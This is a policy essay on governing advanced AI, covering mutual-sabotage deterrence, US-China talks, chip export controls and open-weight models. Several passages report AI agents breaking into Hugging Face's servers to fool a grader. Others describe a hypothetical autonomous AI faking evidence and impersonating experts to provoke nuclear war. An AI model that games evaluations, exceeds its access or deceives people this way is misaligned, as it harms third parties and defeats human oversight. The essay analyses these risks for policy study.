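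In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the winner would be so powerful. They write that the leading country's advantage might stay small. China, they thought, was only about six months behind the United States at the time and could probably steal an American model. Countries could perhaps also protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep a second-strike capability. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a six-month lead could become a huge one once AI does the research.

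Fear may influence governments before anyone knows whether advanced AI could make one country dominant. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that foreign governments could become extremely concerned about an American lead even while the technical possibility of dominance remains deeply uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison fits, but it looks less encouraging now than when they made it in September 2025. The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but inspectors then lost track of its uranium. A government whose AI project had been bombed would also have strong reason to continue in secret, and it could move a copy of a model much more easily than a stock of uranium.

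### Drawing the line

Hendrycks wants to forbid fully automated AI research while allowing AI to help human researchers. Abecassis thinks there is no clear point where one becomes the other. As models improve, they speed up research a little more each year, so a country could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A government couldn't easily ban only the dangerous skills either, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training it.

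Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line doesn't have to be exact to deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without specifying how devastating, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence people's behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague, but they think governments could clarify an inexact line by talking to one another.

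Vagueness is probably a bigger problem here than in either of their examples. If a cyberattack blacked out a country, both sides would know that something serious had happened, even if they hadn't agreed on a threshold. But if a laboratory went from 80% to 90% automated research, even its own staff might not know. And a court can settle a disagreement between two people about what is reasonable, whereas two governments that disagree about a research project have only their own judgement.

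### Seeing how close a rival is

Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not what its computers are working on. Spies might find out, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to try. But even the developer may not have noticed what a foreign agency is looking for. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

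A rival could also mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one. Suppose governments are watching 20 large AI projects, and one is a real bid for dominance. Their spies recognise the real one 90% of the time, and wrongly suspect each of the others 10% of the time. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of alarms would be false.

Inspections would help, and under MAIM the threat of sabotage was supposed to persuade countries to accept them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that countries might begin with rough intelligence and vague threats and improve both over time.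 Nuclear arms control developed in roughly this way, though the first missile limits came more than 20 years after the first Soviet bomb.

Governments may not have 20 years to respond to an AI project. Abecassis notes that some people think an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond, perhaps within weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Even several months would be tight, since governments would have to notice the project, agree on what they were seeing, warn the other side and wait to find out whether it had stopped. They could gain time by setting the red line earlier, but then they would be threatening to attack research that is less obviously dangerous.

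Hendrycks and Khoja's broader defence of MAIM is that sudden breakthroughs and poor intelligence about rivals make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The strength of this defence depends on what governments would do without MAIM. If they would attack one another's projects anyway, it is better to have warnings and agreed steps. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that governments might do nothing, since training an AI model is a normal business activity, unlike bombing a data centre. In that case, adopting MAIM would introduce a new danger.

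### Could sabotage stop a project?

Nuclear deterrence works best when each side's weapons can survive an attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires each side's AI projects to remain easy to damage. A country therefore weakens MAIM if it hides its computers, spreads them over many sites, or puts them underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja think it would be hard to protect AI projects from interference by other states any time soon. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily bury them. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company that stopped to fix these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors. But Wildeford and Delaney had already warned that better methods for training a model across many sites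 could make any single data centre less important.

Sabotage might also do less damage than its planners hoped. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if someone corrupts it. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises Abecassis has taken part in, players representing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. He admits that this is a small sample.

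A delay may not be enough to discourage the attempt. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, argued that a government which obeys the threat loses its programme, and one which ignores it loses at most about the same. It might as well try. If the project costs K, success is worth G and sabotage has a probability m of stopping it, trying pays when

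(1 − m)·G > K

If success is worth 1,000 and the project costs 10, the government is better off not trying only if sabotage is more than 99% likely to work. Its rivals could make the attempt less worthwhile by threatening wider hostilities, but as Abecassis points out, that would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment, with a much greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to continue. If rivals would attack an intelligence recursion but not slower methods, the government has a reason to choose the slower ones. Protecting its data centres would also take money and time away from research. If it fortified them and refused to talk, its rivals would at least have a clearer idea of its intentions.

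Delay is also worth taking seriously because a rival fears the gap between the two countries, and an attack that sets the leader back six months could wipe out a six-month lead. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article similarly argues that stealing a model is itself a kind of MAIM attack because it narrows the gap. Narrowing the gap is a more modest aim than preventing superintelligence, and sabotage seems better suited to it. But the victim can sabotage its attacker's project in return, and if this continues, both countries may take more risks to make up for lost time.

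### Who did it?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the difficulty of attributing attacks weakens MAIM, since advanced AI could imitate another country's methods of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur would be.

Covert sabotage can work for denial, but it can't reliably warn a country that it has crossed a line, which proponents of deterrence also want early attacks to do. If the developer mistakes the damage for a technical fault, it hasn't been warned. If it recognises sabotage but blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against an uninvolved one. To give a clear warning, the attacker has to admit responsibility, at least privately, and then it risks the retaliation that secrecy was supposed to avoid.

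### From a data centre to a war

The United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could reasonably think that attacking an American AI project risked nuclear war, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest that those leaders might prefer to risk American dominance. The United States could try to deter China from sabotaging its AI projects by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, but it might misjudge how much China was willing to risk.

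Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that the country trying to dominate everyone else is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves. They expect opinion to change as governments understand the stakes, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the long run, but a threat has to be believable when a government makes it. For now, most people would see a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre as the start of a war.

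A data centre used to develop advanced AI may also do ordinary work for hospitals and banks. Moving it away from a city would protect the people who live nearby but not the customers who rely on it, including those in countries outside the dispute. Wildeford and Delaney mention the possibility of building specialised sites for AI development. This would make it easier to attack a project without harming bystanders and to identify which sites to monitor. It would be expensive for companies, which can now use the same chips to train a model one month and sell access to it the next.

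Nuclear deterrence targets governments that control their own weapons, whereas MAIM threatens governments over projects that mostly belong to companies. Abecassis worries that governments may leave companies alone for fear of hurting their country's chance of winning the AI race. But investors have billions of dollars in data centers, and insurance policies usually exclude acts of war, so if the threat became believable, investors might ask for restraint before any government did.

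### More than two countries

Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, but other countries could carry out sabotage too. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it gave up hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Each additional country prepared to attack makes the threat more serious, but it could also attack by mistake. If five governments each had an independent 5% chance a year of attacking on bad evidence, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 23% a year.

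MAIM would also be harder to maintain if training became much cheaper and more developers could do it. Governments can watch a few enormous data centres, but probably not hundreds of smaller ones. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, because rivals could monitor and block those steps in practice.

### Race, deter or cooperate?

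*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing to build AGI isn't in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. The paper begins with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, shown in the first column of numbers below. The other two columns are made-up extensions. In the second, each country that races adds a risk of catastrophe that lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5. The third also subtracts 1 from the payoff of any country that races, because its rivals threaten sabotage.

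| What the two countries do | Payoff to country A as racers see it | With the risk of catastrophe | With a threat of sabotage too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Only B races | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 | −2 |

With the racers' payoffs, A does better by racing whatever B does. If the payoffs include the risk of catastrophe, A should race if B races and hold back if B holds back. In this example, A should therefore race only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to race. With the threat of sabotage, A does better by holding back whatever B does.

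Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible. A country that races also makes its rival more likely to race. They prefer cooperation, which would keep most of the benefits of AI with much less risk, and add "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" as a further option.

Their caution about deterrence is sensible, because they also list preventive war among the ways an AI race could kill at least 100 million people. The third column leaves that danger out. If a threat of sabotage made war even slightly more likely, it could do both countries more harm than it prevented. Their doubt that countries are certain to race is less convincing. Officials in Washington say openly that they want to keep the lead, and a Chinese government that believes them has a reason to speed up.

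RAND researchers have looked for a kind of deterrence that doesn't involve attacking anyone's research. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that calmed the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They propose making the United States better able to withstand a rival's breakthrough without slowing American progress. A country that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to panic and strike first, which is also why missile submarines made the Cold War safer. However, nobody knows what it would take to withstand a superintelligence, whereas engineers know how to hide a submarine.

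### Small groups

MAIM would do little to stop a cult or terrorist group that uses AI to help make a weapon. Such a group has no large data centre to sabotage, and some of its members may be willing to die. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang didn't expect deterrence to work against these groups, so they proposed separate measures to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, much as nonproliferation keeps nuclear material away from them.

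Deterrence could still influence groups that have something to lose. The missile developers in northern Yemen who used Claude needed workshops and materials, and their leaders presumably had territory they wanted to keep. They also left records with the company whose model they used, which is how outsiders know about them. Selling AI as an online service can therefore help with attribution, but a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no such records with a developer.

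### An AI acting on its own

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) expresses doubt that deterrence would work on a powerful AI outside human control. Deterrence requires an opponent that notices threats and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. An AI that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power might not respond to threats of sanctions, lawsuits or even bombs. The paper recommends preparing for such an AI with closer monitoring, experiments on isolated machines and trained response teams.

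The July break-in at Hugging Face suggests that, at least for present systems, a threat of punishment may give an AI a reason to hide what it is doing instead of a reason to stop. OpenAI's agents responded to the threat of disqualification by attacking Hugging Face's servers to learn how to fool the grader. Governments can more usefully threaten the people who might build a dangerous AI, and they have to do so before people lose control of it.

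Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear strategy, is concerned that an AI could cause a catalytic war, in which a third party provokes a nuclear conflict between two states because it expects to benefit (*Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, 2026). Strategists usually imagined the third party as a smaller state or a terrorist group. Panda thinks it could be an AI that earns money to pay for its own computing and so keeps running without human help.

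The AI wouldn't need access to any nuclear weapons. In one of Panda's examples, it pays criminals or a militia to start fighting along a disputed border between two nuclear-armed neighbours. In another, it poses online as a human expert on one country's missiles and builds a long record of accuracy. Then, during a crisis, it publishes false evidence that the country has moved its warheads forward. Analysts in the other country trust the source, conclude that they have less warning time than they thought, and put their own forces on higher alert.

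The AI's goal might have nothing to do with war. Panda imagines two nuclear powers preparing to regulate the computers it runs on. The AI could distract them by faking a cyberattack by one on the other. Discovering the AI wouldn't necessarily end the danger, since during a crisis each government might suspect that the other was controlling it.

Panda presents this scenario as a possibility worth considering, and several steps in it are uncertain. An AI would need to stay hidden while earning money, and governments normally check important intelligence against more than one source. The July agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could turn them off. But they attacked an outsider for a goal as ordinary as a good test score, which makes the motive in Panda's scenario easier to believe. Nuclear deterrence gives two governments reasons not to attack each other, but it can't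 stop a third party that fears neither from convincing one of them that an attack has begun.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China took a small step towards dealing with incidents of this kind when Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

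The White House said the two leaders had settled on the term "super intelligence" for the subject, while Xinhua's list uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

An incident channel could be valuable even if the United States and China agree on nothing else. If AI agents from an American company's test had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have suspected the American government. American officials could have used the channel to explain what had happened. But the explanation would have helped only if Chinese officials believed it, and in Panda's scenario an AI might send false messages between the two governments.

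The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the second version, a drone could choose its own target as long as a person had ordered the operation.

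The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. They haven't defined "major operation", said whether a person must approve an attack or need only be able to cancel it, or explained how either country would check that the other was complying. From outside, a missile launched by a computer looks the same as one ordered by an officer, so this promise would be even harder to verify than a limit on the number of missiles.

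The agreement also does not address how far either country may go in developing AI, which is the subject of MAIM. Neither government has announced which projects it would consider intolerable or what it would do about them. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how much the two leaders disagreed on the day they met. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have tariff cuts to finalise.

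## Could states control an AI technology that companies sell?

States could probably keep watch on the largest AI training runs for some years, because these runs need huge numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make. A finished model would be much harder to control, because anyone who has it can copy it. Developers also need less computing each year to match the previous year's leading models. Governments now control some chip sales and require some developers to report, but no treaty lets inspectors check what anyone's chips are computing.

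### Why chips look like uranium

California's law on advanced AI covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train a model. The leading chip of 2023 could do roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second, so a single chip would need about 8,000 years to do that many. Training the model within three months would take about 32,000 such chips. A site with that many chips would use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes and would be about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant.

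Few companies can supply the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and the American company Nvidia dominates chip design. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe this supply chain but doubt that it makes chips a good stand-in for uranium. But several of the 43 works that Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, all of which draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, propose controlling chips much as governments control nuclear material.

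In a complete system, governments would license chip exports, check where the chips went, make developers report large training runs, and inspect what the chips had computed. The table shows how far each part had progressed by early December 2026.

| Part | In force | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | American licences for advanced chips going to China and many other countries | An American ban of at least 18 months on selling China the most powerful chips |
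| Location checks | Sellers and data centres must investigate their customers | A way to verify where each exported chip is |
| Reports on large models | The European Union requires notice of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; California requires safety disclosures and incident reports | A federal law requiring outside evaluators to assess American developers |
| Inspection of training | European officials can demand access to a model to evaluate it | International checks on what chips have computed |

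American federal reporting rules used to be stricter. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Who may buy a chip

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. But a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a chip could still rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

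*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents a lot of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. They also need one for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that someone will send the chips on. Sales to American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the seller files reports.

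The licence requirement for data centres doesn't apply to systems that recommend products or posts online. This exemption spares a large and harmless business, but applying it requires knowing what a customer does with the chips, which nobody can tell from the chips alone.

The Commerce Department, which runs these controls, also approves many sales to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) covers licences for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, although the records don't show that the companies delivered any. If all these chips were as powerful as the one in the example above, they could support about 27 such training runs at once. If the US government thought of chips as fissile material, it would not have approved sales on this scale to its main rival.

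*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed to add three bills tightening limits on chip sales to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. One would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. Older H200 chips can still be sold there case by case. The House included all three in its final version of the defence bill in early December, but Congress had yet to pass it, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got a similar measure removed.

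### Smuggling

Buyers have evidently found ways around the licences. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped smuggle Nvidia's products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. In a separate case in March, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting American servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to an NBC story relayed by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet.

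If that charge is right, one group of smugglers moved goods worth about 25 times as much as the Khan network's largest known sale, the enrichment plant for Libya. The difference isn't surprising, since chips have a huge lawful market. A trading company that orders thousands of them looks like any other customer, but an order for centrifuge parts would raise suspicion.

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills before Congress, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a trusted server. Signals in an optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,000 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways, so it isn't in China. A chip that never responds might be in China, but it might also be broken or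 switched off, so someone has to check in person.

Chip companies have reportedly given different answers about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

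The bill may also allow weaker checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Laiba Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the version a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" audits in place of location signals. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips to fill the gaps, so visits need to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to bring in the requirement, and by then many of the chips the law was meant to track would already be abroad.

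### Chips and nuclear material compared

| | Nuclear material for weapons | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Needs specialised plants, which few countries have | Few companies can make the best ones, but others are learning |
| Civilian demand | Limited, and most power stations use uranium unsuitable for a bomb | Very large, and the same chips do dangerous and ordinary work |
| How much a project needs | The IAEA still counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a first bomb | Less each year for the same result |
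| Can people copy the product? | No, every bomb needs its own material | Yes, they can copy a trained model like any other file |

The comparison is weakest on the amount of computing needed. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in two years and 500 in four. If the plutonium needed for a bomb shrank at the same rate, it would fall from 8 kg to 125 grams in four years, and a safeguards inspector's job would be much harder.

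The supply of computing is also growing. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing needed to train a model of a given quality also kept halving at its past rate, one year's new chips could train about seven times as many such models as the previous year's.

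This affects two aims of control very differently. A government that wants to monitor whoever is training the most advanced model can keep raising its threshold, because the largest runs keep growing and few companies can afford them. But to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, it has to leave the threshold fixed, and more developers will be able to reach that threshold every year. Chip controls can delay the spread of such an ability but can't prevent it permanently.

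### The case against the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn think that governments shouldn't try to copy nuclear nonproliferation at all. They describe it as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can do without. They think AI has no such ingredient, because the present lead in chips is temporary and export controls give other countries a reason to develop substitutes.

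They also point out that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, so a government that withheld it from other countries would deprive them of much more than a weapon. AI companies also earn money by making their models widely available.

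The value of AI also varies by degree. A somewhat worse AI model is only somewhat less useful, whereas even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. They would rather have bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration or the International Civil Aviation Organization set standards for particular uses of AI.

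The point about continuous value is right for competition between countries, where being six months behind matters. It is less reassuring about misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only a model that is good enough, and a model that was good enough last year still is. Each kind of harm may well have a sharp threshold, even though AI improves gradually.

The point about profit depends on what companies sell. Russia supplies fuel to Iran's Bushehr reactor and takes the used fuel back, so Iran can generate electricity without Russia handing over the means to make a bomb. An AI company similarly keeps control of a model when it sells access to the model on its own computers, but it loses that control if it publishes the model's weights.

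Hatz defends the nuclear comparison differently. She found that researchers often use it to work out what won't succeed with AI, and that differences between the two technologies can make it more useful for this. That is a sensible reason to study nuclear history, but not a reason to copy nuclear institutions.

### The case for control

The main argument for control is that AI could make cheap, lethal weapons available to many more people. Deterrence works best with a few governments that have something to lose. Even if each new actor were very unlikely to attack, a thousand of them together would be dangerous. Police and armies can't threaten a thousand groups as carefully as nuclear states threaten one another, so it would be better if most of those groups never got the means to attack.

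Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2025 that it was still uncertain whether AI would give unskilled people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction. They added that physics graduates also make such weapons easier to get, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. But a physicist takes many years to train, can refuse to help and can only work on one project at a time. Thousands of people can run copies of the same model at once, and anyone with its weights can undo its training to refuse.

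The evidence is strongest for computer attacks, because software is all an attacker needs. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes how attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October 2026. According to public reports, they used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

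Biological and chemical weapons still require materials, equipment and practical skill, as Aum Shinrikyo found. Governments can therefore control those too, for example by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. This might prevent more harm per dollar than trying to contain every capable model, at least until laboratories can do the practical work without skilled people.

### Is a training run easier to inspect than AI?

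AI as a whole belongs in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, along with drones. Inspectors couldn't tell a military model from a civilian one without examining it closely, and companies and armed forces use AI so widely that a close look would reveal many other secrets. There are far fewer large training runs to inspect, because only a few companies and governments can afford them. They also need sites that satellites can see. Inspecting only these runs would follow the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

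Inspectors also wouldn't need to know what a model was for if a treaty limited the size of training runs. A run above the limit would be a violation whether the developer wanted to design missiles or medicines. The Acheson–Lilienthal report used the same reasoning when it proposed to forbid any enrichment plant under national control. However, such rules also forbid useful civilian work.

That leaves the problem of secrets. A data centre may hold the most valuable files a company owns, and the same chips may serve hospitals and armies. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training without exposing the model. It has three steps:

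- Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of part of the model it is training, in a form that inspectors can check later but can't use to copy the model.
- The developer keeps enough records to prove which training run produced the snapshot, and so how large the run was.
- Governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine many chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check the snapshots from 100 declared chips chosen at random, they have about a 96% chance of including at least one that took part. But if the country uses 32,000 smuggled chips that it never declared, the sample will miss all of them. Inspection therefore depends on stopping the smuggling first, just as nuclear safeguards depend on finding secret enrichment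 plants.

If such a check worked, large training runs would be closer to nuclear technology than to drones, because inspectors would have to enter the facilities but would learn little that was useful for other purposes. The check is still only a proposal, and developers are finding ways to make powerful models without one enormous run. They can spread training over many sites, or keep improving a model after the main run. They can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which takes far less computing, so a limit on the size of training runs could miss the smaller model. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models in order to reproduce their abilities.

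### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for state control because the developer gives away the finished product. In April 2026, two House committees, chaired by Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They examined the home-rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that companies use the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform well.

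The chairmen warn that these models are very hard to trace. A company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies then use. They compare this with the network equipment of the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Engineers can find physical equipment, such as a radio on a mobile phone mast, more easily than a renamed model inside another company's product.

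Their evidence about cyber abilities is more troubling. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could, by itself, build complete tools for breaking into computers. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen say that anyone can remove the safeguards on Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

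Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell it. The restrictions may have slowed Zhipu, but it still matched a restricted American model within months. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public therefore gave defenders about five months to fix the weaknesses the model could find. That was useful, but nuclear controls delayed some countries for decades.

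Market incentives only partly explain why Chinese developers give models away. The chairmen write that these companies are making heavy losses, that state investment funds support them, and that Chinese officials want other countries to depend on Chinese technology. A government can evidently pay to spread a technology as well as to restrict it. The developers still have some commercial motive, since new licences require some large business users to negotiate separate terms.

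The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring companies to list which models their products contain. These measures would reduce the government's dependence on China, but they would not stop a criminal who already has a copy of a model from using it.

The chairmen also want the United States to develop its own open-weight alternative, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open-weight models. These models make sense as a response to Chinese influence, but people can strip out their safeguards and misuse them just as easily. The United States would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish before it could treat advanced AI like fissile material and also encourage its companies to give it away.

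### A project run by the government

A government could take over the development of the most advanced AI, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

Public ownership would remove the pressure to release a model early to make sales. It could also bring better security than most companies have, although Toby Ord, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, notes that Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite its security. Ord expects rival teams would stay close behind an AI project even if it were guarded as well as the atomic bomb project was.

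The American weapons programme also shows the dangers of state control. The government would be the developer, customer and regulator of AI, and could classify evidence of its own mistakes, as it did after the Goldsboro accident. A race with China could replace commercial pressure with military pressure. Congress could create a nuclear monopoly in 1946 without taking a product away from any customers, but companies already sell AI throughout the economy. The government would have to buy them out, shut them down or accept that they would keep developing powerful models alongside its own.

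### Licensing, as for medicines

Licensing would leave AI in private hands but require a company to show that a model is safe before selling it. The American rules on medicines show why it matters who has the burden of proof. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, didn't have to prove that the drug was dangerous, so she could keep asking for better evidence that it was safe. While she waited, doctors in other countries discovered that the drug had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies.

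A rule like this would help with harms that are too large for a company to pay for, because the company would have to take precautions before an accident, not just compensate people afterwards. It would also stop a careless company from gaining an advantage over competitors by skipping tests. China already requires public AI services to pass a security assessment and register, although its rules mostly cover political content.

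However, AI is harder to test than a medicine because people can ask a general model to do almost anything, whereas a drug has a limited list of intended uses. A licence to sell would also come too late to prevent accidents inside a laboratory, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, so companies would need permission for dangerous tests too. Nor can a regulator recall an open-weight model as it can a drug.

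### Anthropic's draft bill

A bill drafted by Anthropic takes nearly the opposite approach to the rules on medicines. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after the company circulated it in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

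The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators. Kelsey could have done little under a rule like this, since she had doubts about thalidomide but no proof of imminent harm. The word "imminent" could also exclude some very serious risks. A model with a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe would have an expected cost of $5 billion a year, but a judge might reasonably find that the catastrophe was not imminent.

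Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A company could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register, but they wouldn't have to meet any standard. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome checks. This criticism is strong because a company that wants a quick release would have a strong reason to hire the least demanding evaluator, much as a dangerous customer prefers a DNA supplier that doesn't screen.

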